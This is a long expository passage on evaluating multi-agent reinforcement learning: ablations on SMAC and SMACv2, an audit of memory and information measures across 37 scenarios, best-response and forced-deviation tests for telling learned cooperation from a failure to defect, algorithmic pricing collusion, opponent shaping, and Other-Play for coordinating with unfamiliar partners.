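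The two-colossi map shows why a failed ablation is weak evidence that a map requires observation. MAPPO's time-only agents learned nothing there, but QMIX then found a good time-only policy.

Time-only agents can still concentrate their fire on one enemy, because training can fix in advance which agent shoots at what and when. They are coordinated in the limited sense that their actions match, but they don't respond to each other during the battle. The fixed plan works because units start in the same places and the scripted enemies behave the same way every time.

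The time-only agents could still tell which enemies were close, because Ellis and colleagues let them see SMAC's list of the actions each agent can currently take. The list includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within shooting range. The result shows that agents can win without the normal observations, but it probably overstates how well they can do knowing only the time.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues used QMIX agents trained normally. They trained a new network to predict the team's estimated value at each step, with all information about the battle hidden from the network. Its typical error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of an episode. They took this as further evidence that observations matter little in SMAC.

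Being able to predict a team's remaining reward from elapsed time is weak evidence that its agents don't need to observe the battle. If a team nearly always wins, its remaining reward falls in much the same way in every battle, so elapsed time can predict it well even if every agent bases every move on careful observation. Agents given only the time are better evidence because they had to choose actions.

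### SMACv2 and information that only a teammate has

To stop agents from replaying a sequence, Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 with three changes:

- Each episode draws the units on a team at random from three types.
- Starting positions are random. The agents either start on one side with the enemies mirrored on the other, or start in the middle with enemies on the four diagonals.
- Most units have their real sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, where SMAC gave all units the same ranges.

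Agents that saw only the timestep learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, including maps where QMIX and MAPPO both won often. Hiding the observations also raised the error in predicting the team's value, by at least 0.12 of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 0.07 on the SMAC maps. Part of the SMACv2 increase may come from less predictable results, since agents win less reliably there.

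The failure of the time-only agents suggests that agents in SMACv2 must observe the battle, but not that they must coordinate, since an agent might need to see only the enemies. Ellis and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, "meaningful partial observability", which requires one agent to see something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent can neither see nor infer.

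One version of SMACv2 is designed to require coordination. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see that enemy when it is in range. Every other agent has a probability p of being able to see it, drawn once and fixed for the rest of the episode. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some cases when p was 1. When p was 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and raising p to 0.5 helped little.

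The gap shows that the hidden information is valuable, but not that the agents learned to pass it on. The low scores suggest that they mostly did not. Ellis and colleagues also had to remove the list of available actions from this version, because the results for p = 0 and p = 1 were similar with the list in place. They think the list encourages agents to favour attacks, because only possible attacks will go through. This is another reason to suspect that the list helped the time-only agents in SMAC.

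### Conventions that replace observation

Agents can also ignore their observations in a game that seems to demand close attention to others. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues designed a Prediction Game for four agents in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025). At each step, every agent chooses one of four actions and predicts what the other three agents will choose. Each agent sees its two neighbours' last actions, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions.

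The researchers trained agents with and without memory, using independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent has its own critic. They also trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones. Each scripted agent cycles through actions, repeating each one for a fixed number of steps, and starts each episode at a random point in the cycle.

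| Average score | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners from training | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did nearly as well as sighted ones because the agents had settled on a convention. If agent 1 always plays action 3, the others can learn to predict this without looking.

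After the replacement, the scores are close to what guessing would give. A remaining learner can still predict the other learner correctly, but has a one in four chance of predicting each scripted agent correctly. If each prediction counts equally, it is right (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 50% of the time. The sighted agents could have done better by watching the scripted agents, but they had not learned to.

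Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners from the start. Agents with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The algorithm could therefore learn to observe and remember, but the original game provided no incentive to do so.

This demonstration is clean, but it uses a game built for the purpose. The closest parallel in an established benchmark comes from MABrax, where separate agents control parts of a simulated robot's body. Blind agents achieved non-trivial returns in several of its tasks.

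### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this work to 37 shared-reward scenarios from MPE, Hanabi, MABrax, two versions of Overcooked, and SMAX, a faster re-creation of SMAC that includes maps in the style of both SMAC and SMACv2. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, ten times per scenario. They left MAPPO out of the original Overcooked because every agent there already sees the whole kitchen, so giving the critic the full state adds nothing.

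The simplest measure is the memory gap,

Δ = J(policy with memory) − J(policy without memory),

where J is the average return. The researchers paired runs that started from the same random seed and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive ones dominate.

The other measures use information theory. The entropy of an action, H(A), measures how unpredictable it is. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes left has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces this uncertainty:

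I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X).

Suppose two agents each go left half the time and always choose opposite sides. Seeing one agent's choice reveals the other's, so the mutual information between their choices is 1 bit. If they choose independently, it is 0. The conditional version, I(X; A | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A for an observer who already knows Z.

In the formulas below, Oᵢ and Aᵢ are agent i's current observation and action, Mᵢ is its memory, and τᵢ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. Each measure is divided by the uncertainty to be explained, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

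- Observation–action relevance is how well an agent's current observation predicts its action: I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ) / H(Aᵢ).
- History–action relevance is how much the agent's past adds to that: I(Mᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ) / H(Aᵢ | Oᵢ). For policies without memory, the researchers used a window of recent observations as M.
- Private information flow is how much agent i's past and current observation help to predict agent j's action, for an observer who already knows everything agent j has seen: I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ).
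- Same-step coupling is how much one agent's action says about another's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations explain: I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ).
- Influence over time is how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action, given agent j's own past: I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), averaged over the episode and divided by the average of H(Aⱼ | τⱼ).

Estimates of mutual information are often above 0 even when two variables are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated every measure, and counted a result as meaningful if the original value exceeded the average for the shuffled data. They treated memory as helpful only if the memory gap was significant and history–action relevance also passed this test. The table gives the number of scenarios that met each criterion.

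| | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

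Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks often doesn't require agents to remember, infer hidden information and coordinate, the demands that make the general problem hard. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, but it contributed only three scenarios.

### What the memory results establish

Memory significantly raised returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios, 15 of them in MPE and SMAX. If memory never helped, about two of the 37 tests would still come out positive by chance at the 5% level. Chance could therefore explain the single positive result among the five MABrax robots, but it cannot explain the 15 in MPE and SMAX.

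The remaining 21 scenarios are harder to interpret. A policy with memory can ignore it, so the best policy with memory is never worse than the best one without. Yet agents with memory had a median return 220 points lower in one Overcooked V1 kitchen and 1,028 points lower on MABrax's four-legged robot. Their networks must have been harder to train, and this difficulty can also hide a real benefit of memory in other scenarios.

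Hanabi is the most important case because players have to draw conclusions from one another's hints over many turns. Agents with memory scored only 0.28 points more than agents without it, out of a maximum of 25, and the difference was not significant. The 2025 paper reports a similar result and concludes that its Hanabi setup does not test memory-based reasoning about other players, noting that agents had less to remember because they could see the whole discard pile. The 2026 audit instead says that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory. The audit's reading is safer because the result covers only these two standard algorithms, and a stronger one might benefit from memory.

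A positive gap is also ambiguous, because a network with memory can count steps, and in a predictable game its advantage may come from knowing the time step. This might help reconcile the audit with the earlier SMAC results. Memory helped on all nine of SMAX's versions of the old SMAC maps, including some where Ellis and colleagues found that agents that saw only the time step did as well as agents that could see the game. To test this, researchers could give the time step to the agents without memory and see whether the gap closes.

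### Problems with the information measures

All these measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO happened to learn, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge. Agents might coordinate in a game that doesn't require it, or fail to coordinate in one that does.

Private information flow should always be 0, because an agent can act only on what it has seen and remembered. If agent i spots an enemy, this can affect agent j only through something agent j observes, such as agent i turning round, and the formula already accounts for agent j's observations. As long as the record includes everything each policy receives, and the agents don't share random numbers, agent i's history can't improve the prediction of agent j's action, so a positive value must be an estimation error.

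Policies without memory offer an easy check on the estimates. They choose actions from the current observation alone, so their history–action relevance should be 0. But in Overcooked V1's ring-shaped kitchen, the reported value was 0.17 for IPPO without memory and 0.09 for IPPO with it. On the four-legged robot, IPPO agents without memory scored 0.46 for history–action relevance and 0.50 for private information flow. The estimates are clearly unreliable at this scale.

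Comparing the estimates with those from shuffled data doesn't solve the problem. An agent's action depends strongly on its own observation, and the estimation method probably removes only part of this dependence. Because teammates see related things, the remainder can look like information from a teammate. Shuffling the actions also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation, so this error raises the estimates from the real data but not those from the shuffled data.

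Same-step coupling should also be 0 for agents without memory, since each draws its action separately after receiving its observation. Agents with memory can show real coupling because they may be following a shared plan that began earlier. All five Overcooked V1 kitchens met the criterion, but with estimates of only 0.01 to 0.02, meaning that one agent's action accounted for 1% or 2% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's. Hanabi, with an estimate of about 0.01, did not meet it.

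Influence over time is better founded because it leaves out agent j's current observation, so agent i's earlier actions can count through their effect on what agent j now sees. The measure makes most sense in an MPE task where a stationary speaker knows the goal and must guide a listener to it through a narrow message channel. Influence from speaker to listener exceeded 0.15 in this task, the highest value in the three MPE tasks.

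Even so, an agent can influence another without coordinating with it, for example by blocking a corridor. In many scenarios, the influence estimates are also nearly the same as those for private information flow. On the four-legged robot, both were 0.50 for IPPO agents without memory. One of these figures should be 0, so the other probably contains much of the same error.

### A rule that makes coordination easy to find

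How the audit combines its results makes it even more likely to find that a property is present. For each run, Tessera and colleagues took the highest value among the agents, and then the highest among the training set-ups, of which there were usually four (IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory). They call this conservative, but it is conservative only about declaring that a property is absent.

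Suppose a measure is only random noise, so that it exceeds the shuffled average half the time. With four independent set-ups, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The actual errors can't be this simple, because none of the three SMACv2-style maps met the criterion for same-step coupling, which would be very unlikely at those odds. But the rule still offers little protection against chance results. A stricter rule would require a value above 95% of the shuffled results, adjust for the number of set-ups tried, and use shuffled data that keep each agent's link to its own observations.

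Tessera and colleagues present a comparison of two versions of Overcooked as a validation of their method. In Overcooked V1, both cooks see everything, and private information flow met the criterion in 20% of kitchens. Overcooked V2, designed for tests with unfamiliar partners, hides some information from each cook, and the share rose to 82%. The design would suggest an increase, but V2 also had four set-ups per kitchen while V1 had two, so each V2 kitchen had more chances to meet the criterion. If each set-up had a 20% chance of a false positive, a V1 kitchen would meet the criterion 36% of the time and a V2 kitchen 59%.

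Six of V2's eleven kitchens are also new, and their highest estimates lie between 0.10 and 0.12. The five kitchens that appear in both versions range from 0.03 to 0.08 in V1 and from 0.03 to 0.13 in V2. Something changed with the new kitchens, but agents can't have acted on information they never received.

For SMAX, the share was 67% on both the SMAC maps and the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because it included only three SMACv2-style maps, and a different result on one would have moved their share to 33% or 100%.

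The audit's ablation results are more reliable than its information measures. Agents without memory matched or beat agents with memory in many scenarios, which shows that those scores don't require memory. Another direct test added noise to the observations of agents without memory in two MPE tasks. Returns fell further in the task with the higher observation–action relevance, so that measure may be informative, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

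### Kitchens that one cook can manage

Designers can also build the need for a partner into the environment. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn Overcooked kitchens one after another, describes the problem with letting the layout determine whether agents need each other. In some kitchens, two agents share one connected space and either can finish a soup alone. In others, counters divide them and they have to pass ingredients across. An average score across a set of kitchens therefore doesn't separate tasks that need a partner from tasks that don't.

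The benchmark adds one setting that always separates the agents, so that none can cook alone, and another that divides the recipe's steps between roles. It also measures coordination separately from soup deliveries. This matters because coordination could get worse during training while the score stayed the same.

Agents that have to interact may still not respond to each other. In a divided kitchen, one cook could put an onion on the counter every ten steps and the other could collect it on the same fixed schedule, without either reacting to the other. A divided kitchen therefore needs the same ablations as any other kitchen.

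### A short procedure

Researchers can apply four tests to a shared-reward task, using the same training budget and at least as many training runs as for the full agents. They should tune each restricted version separately, since a badly tuned one will make the task look more demanding than it is.

1. Train a time-only policy, which sees only the agent's index and the time step. If the game normally provides a list of available actions, remove it and treat an impossible action as doing nothing, as Ellis and colleagues did in their hidden-information version of SMACv2. A high score means that a rehearsed sequence is enough.

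2. Train policies without memory, once with the time step and once without it. If they match policies with memory, the score doesn't require agents to remember what others did. If memory lowers the score, the networks with memory are probably undertrained and the comparison is not informative.

3. Train independent learners and compare them with agents that share a critic during training. On SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues found that IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically. In the audit, MAPPO's median return was higher in ten of the eleven Overcooked V2 kitchens. This test is the easiest to misread. Independent learners still train together and can form conventions, so their success shows that the shared critic is unnecessary and not that coordination is.

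4. Replace one partner with an agent that stands idle, and then with one that acts at random. Do this first with the finished policies, then train a new agent alongside the idle partner from the start. An idle agent may block the way and a random one may help by accident, so it is worth trying both.

The last test needs a comparison with what one agent can do alone, because losing a partner also halves the workforce. Suppose again that a trained pair delivers ten soups. With an idle partner, one of the original cooks delivers two, but a cook trained beside an idle partner delivers five. Two such cooks could deliver ten by working separately if they kept out of each other's way, so the pair's score is not evidence that they divided the work. The drop to two shows that the original cook depended on its partner's habits. If the cook trained beside an idle partner delivered nothing, even after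 careful tuning, the kitchen would probably require two active cooks. The time-only test would then show whether they had to watch each other.

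## Telling cooperation from a failure to learn defection

Suppose two trained agents play Coins for a whole episode and neither takes a coin of the other's colour. Each agent may be avoiding those coins because its partner would retaliate, so taking them would not increase its return. Or neither agent may have learned that taking them would increase its return. The agents' actions and returns are the same in both cases.

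Learned cooperation and a failure to learn defection predict different behavior only when somebody defects. If the trained agents never defect, researchers have to create defections themselves to tell the two explanations apart.

### Two tests

The best-response test checks whether an agent has missed a chance to earn more:

1. Train the agents as usual, then freeze every policy except one, so that the partners stop learning.
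2. Replace the remaining agent with a new learner and train it against the frozen partners.
3. Compare its return with that of the agent it replaced. If it earns more by defecting, the original agent was missing an opportunity.

A gain by the new learner is strong evidence, but the absence of a gain is weak evidence because the new learner may also have failed to find the best policy. In small games, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best response exactly. The new learner should also receive the game's original rewards. Agents trained with a penalty for getting ahead of others may have learned that defection earns more of the original reward and still avoid it, so researchers should repeat the test for these agents with the penalty included.

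The forced-deviation test looks for retaliation directly:

1. Let the trained agents play until their behaviour is steady.
2. Override one agent's actions briefly so that it defects.
3. Return control to its policy and record what every agent does next.
4. Compare the deviating agent's return with its return in an undisturbed run from the same state.

Researchers can make a trained agent deviate from cooperation and observe how its partners respond. If the partners retaliate strongly enough, the deviation lowers the agent's return. If cooperation then resumes, it can survive an occasional mistake. This test needs no further training, but it covers only the deviations that the researchers try.

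### A worked example

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, repeated indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, two agents that always cooperate each earn 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9²) + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Two agents that play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last action, also earn 30 each.

Against an agent that always cooperates, a new learner can defect every round and earn 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 13. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 21. Cooperating every round earns 30, the most the new learner can get.

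The table adds two policies. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

| Both agents play | Return in self-play | Best return against this policy | After one forced defection | Deviating agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 40 | Nothing changes | 31 |
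| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | The agents take turns defecting forever | 21.1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 30 | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 29.2 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | Mutual defection forever | 13 |

Both tests separate always-cooperate from the other policies. Tit-for-tat also shows that the threat of retaliation can make cooperation the best choice even if the agents don't return to steady cooperation after a forced defection. Each agent copies the other's last action, so the defection passes back and forth indefinitely.

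Retaliation must also be severe enough to make defecting worse than cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.4, an agent that defects against win-stay lose-shift earns 4 now and 1 in the next round, a discounted total of 4.4, while cooperating in both rounds earns 4.2. The same punishment and recovery would follow, but the agent would gain by defecting. Researchers therefore need to calculate the deviating agent's return as well as look at the pattern of actions.

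### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers that both charge high prices face a similar dilemma, because each could win customers by undercutting the other. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing price cuts. Collusion is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense. Simulated markets are simple enough for researchers to run both tests thoroughly.

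In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that simultaneously pick one of 15 prices each in every period. Each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.9. The sellers don't communicate and know nothing about the market in advance.

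Each seller uses Q-learning and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. This gives it 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each state s and price a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted profit it can expect. After each period it updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next price a′, δ = 0.95 is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The seller explores by choosing prices at random, always at first and then less and less often. Otherwise it chooses the price with the highest estimate.

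Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the combinations.

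For the best-response test, Calvano and colleagues calculated each seller's exact best response to its rival's final policy. In one representative setting, with an average profit gain of 85%, both sellers were playing best responses in about half the sessions. Over all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%.

They then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut, and the deviating seller lost 3–4% of its discounted profit.

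The most persuasive evidence comes from two controls in which retaliation could not sustain high prices. In the first, sellers had no memory, so they could not respond to a price cut, and the profit gain was only slightly more than the coarse price grid could produce by itself. In the second, sellers had a discount factor of 0.35, so they cared too little about the future for later retaliation to deter them. Their profit gain was 16%, of which the grid could account for about 12 percentage points. The algorithm therefore learned to undercut when nothing deterred it, which makes it less likely that the high prices in the main experiment came from a failure to discover undercutting.

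The evidence of retaliation was much weaker when a seller entered and left the market at random. The sellers played best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions, and a sizeable fraction of price cuts were profitable. The profit gain was still close to 60%, so profits alone would not have shown how much weaker the retaliation was.

### High prices from poor exploration

Other simulations have produced high prices without retaliation. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Waltman and Kaymak in which learners with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than learners with both. The learners without memory cannot have been avoiding punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the best policy.

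Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and quickly reach seemingly collusive decisions. They argue that such results could come from imperfect exploration, without sophisticated strategies. For example, an agent may try a price cut when its rival happens to charge even less. If it then stops exploring, it may never learn that the same cut would usually have been profitable.

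In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied by comparing two methods of exploration. Under optimistic initialisation, all the estimates start far too high. When an agent tries a price and the profit falls short of the estimate, it lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. It explores only because untried prices still have higher estimates. Under random exploration, the estimates start at neutral values and the agent tries prices at random, as in the 2020 study.

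In the new experiment, the two sellers offered identical products at a unit cost of 1, and customers would pay up to 2.

| | Optimistic initialisation | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Prices well above cost | Almost always the lowest price above cost, about 1.07 |
| Memory, little concern for the future | High prices | Competitive prices |
| Memory, strong concern for the future | High prices | High prices, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

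The forced-deviation test separated the causes of the high prices. Sellers trained with random exploration punished price cuts. Sellers trained with optimistic initialisation did not, whether they had no memory or gave almost no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues call high prices genuine collusion when sellers punish price cuts, and spurious collusion when they do not.

This reply is consistent with much of the critics' point, since poor exploration clearly can produce high prices. But it makes poor exploration a less convincing explanation of the 2020 results, because random exploration led to competitive prices when collusion could not be an equilibrium.

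### Disputes over the punishment

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplified the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 0.3375, S = 0.1180, T = 0.3679 and P = 0.2229. With one period of memory, there are only 16 possible policies, so they could check all 256 pairs. The only equilibria had both sellers playing always-defect, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift.

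Of 1,000 simulations, 41% ended with both sellers playing win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% with grim trigger and 3.6% with always-defect. The remaining 53% or so did not end in an equilibrium, although their prices could still be high. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not systematically learn to collude.

Their criterion, however, requires a policy to be the best response in every state, including states that the sellers never reach during normal play. Two tit-for-tat agents would fail, because once they start taking turns defecting, either would do better to cooperate twice and end the cycle. Yet in the worked example nobody could gain by defecting against tit-for-tat. Calvano and colleagues' figure of about half covers only the states that the sellers reach, and they acknowledge that their sellers very rarely play best responses in every state. The 53% therefore includes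 some pairs that could pass the best-response test described here, so it does not measure the share of spurious cooperation.

den Boer and colleagues also argue that policies without a collusive strategy can produce the same pattern of price cuts and recovery. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises are followed by price wars too, and that some algorithms settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from them. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, since even grim trigger punishes price rises, though they find it puzzling that the algorithms learn to do so. The finding suggests a useful control. Researchers should also force a harmless or generous deviation, because a partner that responds to every disturbance in the same way may not be responding to defection in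 particular.

The punishment that follows a deviation can come from the deviating agent's own policy. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn reward-and-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. Suppose a seller's policy keeps its price low for several periods whenever it cuts its price. A forced cut would then lower its profit even if the rival did nothing. A best-response test would reveal this, because a new seller without that policy could undercut the unresponsive rival and keep the gain.

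Lambin argued in a conference talk that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishment schemes are spurious. The best-response test bears directly on this claim because only one agent learns at a time. If simultaneous learning were the whole explanation, a seller should usually be able to gain substantially by undercutting a frozen rival. The average loss of 0.2% in Calvano and colleagues' representative setting suggests otherwise, at least for that market.

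Recent work supports both explanations in different settings. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders in a financial market and found that they colluded through two mechanisms, each arising under different conditions. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), Q-learning sellers again learned to punish price deviations, and the most successful learned win-stay lose-shift. A later version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. This matters for competition policy, but slow learning does not make the resulting cooperation less genuine.

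### Opponent shaping in Coins

The pricing algorithms treat their rivals as part of the environment, whereas opponent shaping trains an agent to influence what its partner learns. In each trial, the shaping agent plays many episodes with a partner that is still learning. The shaping agent updates its policy only after the trial, and it learns to maximise its total return over all the episodes. It can therefore benefit from accepting low returns in early episodes if this teaches the partner a habit that the shaping agent can use later.

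Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their own method, Shaper, remembers both the current episode and earlier episodes of the trial. An older method, M-FOS, splits these two kinds of memory between two networks. Another, Good Shepherd, has no memory. The table gives average returns per episode, the shaping agent's first and its partner's second. The larger game is explained below.

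| | Coins | Larger Prisoner's Dilemma game |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |

In Coins, Shaper exploits its partner. In early episodes, Shaper is more likely to take a coin of its own colour when its partner has already taken a coin of the partner's own colour (25%, compared with 15% when neither has taken a coin). This encourages the partner to prefer its own coins. Shaper then increasingly takes coins of both colours, and its partner ends up earning less than the 0 expected from mutual defection. A count of stolen coins would make the partner look cooperative, but it leaves Shaper's coins alone because Shaper trained it to.

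Shaping agents can also hinder their partner's learning by collecting all the coins before the partner can reach them. The same problem can make a best-response test misleading, because a new learner that rarely gets a reward may never discover that defection would bring it more. Khan and colleagues suggest checking that a new learner can make progress against a fixed, fully trained ordinary agent. In Coins, letting each agent see the grid from its own position instead of a fixed viewpoint helped.

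### Whether Coins tests memory

Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper in Coins, which is surprising because retaliation seems to require memory. Khan and colleagues found that the current state often shows what happened before. If both players and a coin are on the same square, either they all started the episode there, which has a probability of 0.12%, or both players went for the same coin and its replacement appeared beneath them. In the second case, one player must have defected, because the first coin belonged to only one of them.

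An agent without memory can react to such traces, so successful shaping in Coins doesn't show that an agent remembers its partner's past behaviour. The memory tests described for shared-reward tasks would lead to the same conclusion. Agents without memory are therefore also a poor control in Coins, because they can sometimes retaliate there, which they could not do in the pricing studies.

### How the results change in larger games

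The larger game in the table is "IPD in the Matrix", a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Melting Pot. Agents explore a grid they can only partly see and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one agent hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the share of each coin an agent holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. The game has about 30 times as many states as the environments used in earlier tests of opponent shaping.

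Here Shaper earned clearly more than Good Shepherd, and both Shaper and its partner earned about four times as much as ordinary learners. A second grid game is based on matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. There, Shaper gained 0.14 per episode at its partner's expense, while Good Shepherd gained nothing. Khan and colleagues conclude that Coins is inadequate for studying this kind of long interaction.

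High joint returns in the Prisoner's Dilemma game do not show that retaliation sustains cooperation. Early in a trial, Shaper picks up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. Its partner finds mostly "cooperate" coins, earns some reward from them and learns to keep collecting them. The partner may therefore cooperate because it had little chance to learn defection. Researchers could test this by training a new learner against the trained Shaper and giving the learner plenty of "defect" coins.

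Shaping also works on language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two ordinary learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled on mutual defection and averaged a reward of 1 per step. A learner paired with a shaping agent averaged 0.1, which is possible only if it sometimes cooperated while the shaping agent defected. In matching pennies, the shaping agent averaged 0.99 and its opponent −0.99. The extra information in the shaping agent's observations did not fully explain the effect.

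### Running the tests in Coins

A shaping agent that keeps its memory between episodes can still change its behaviour after its network is frozen. When Khan and colleagues stopped a partner's learning after two episodes of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper responded by switching to whatever worked best against the partner's final policy. In a best-response test, such an agent could still be shaping the new learner. Researchers should run the test twice, once with the agent's memory carried over between episodes and once with it reset.

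For ordinary agents, the benchmarks are the returns calculated earlier for the 500-step version of Coins, about 25 for mutual cooperation and 37.5 for a lone defector. If a new learner gets close to 37.5 against the frozen partner, the partner's restraint does not depend on retaliation. If the learner tries stealing and its return then goes back to about 25, retaliation is the likelier explanation, provided the learner can learn against a competent opponent.

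For the forced-deviation test, researchers can steer one agent to a coin of its partner's colour, return control to its policy, and count how many coins of the agent's colour the partner takes over the next 50 steps. They should then repeat the run from the same state, but steer the agent an equal distance to a coin of its own colour. If the partner takes more of the agent's coins in the first run, that is evidence of retaliation. Agents without memory could serve as a better control if new coins appeared away from both players, because this would remove the clearest trace of past defection.

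## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Two agents can pass every test described so far and still cooperate only with each other, because they rely on habits that other partners can't interpret. To check for this, researchers train several teams separately and then swap partners. An agent's self-play score is its return with the partner it trained with, which is often a copy of itself. Its cross-play score is its return with a partner from a separate training run.

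### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they receive nothing.

A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, say the fourth. Nothing in the rules favours the fourth lever, so another pair may settle on the seventh. If separately trained agents are equally likely to have settled on any of the nine, two strangers match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that players can single out from the payoffs alone. Two strangers who both choose it for this reason score 0.9, but ordinary training doesn't lead agents to choose it because they can score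 1 with a familiar partner.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In every episode, the program shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each agent, so one agent's "lever 4" may be the other's "lever 7". Two agents that always choose "lever 4" now match only one time in nine. The shuffle never moves the 0.9 lever. In general, Other-Play looks for the joint policy π that maximises

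E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from those that leave the game unchanged.

If both agents choose the 0.9 lever with probability q, their expected return under Other-Play is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9. This is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1. As q rises from 0, the return first falls, because the 0.9 lever is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it more than about 11% of the time. A learner that started by choosing all ten levers equally often would choose it only 10% of the time, so it could get stuck at the lower return of 0.11. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times and report that Other-Play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever, in training and with unfamiliar partners.

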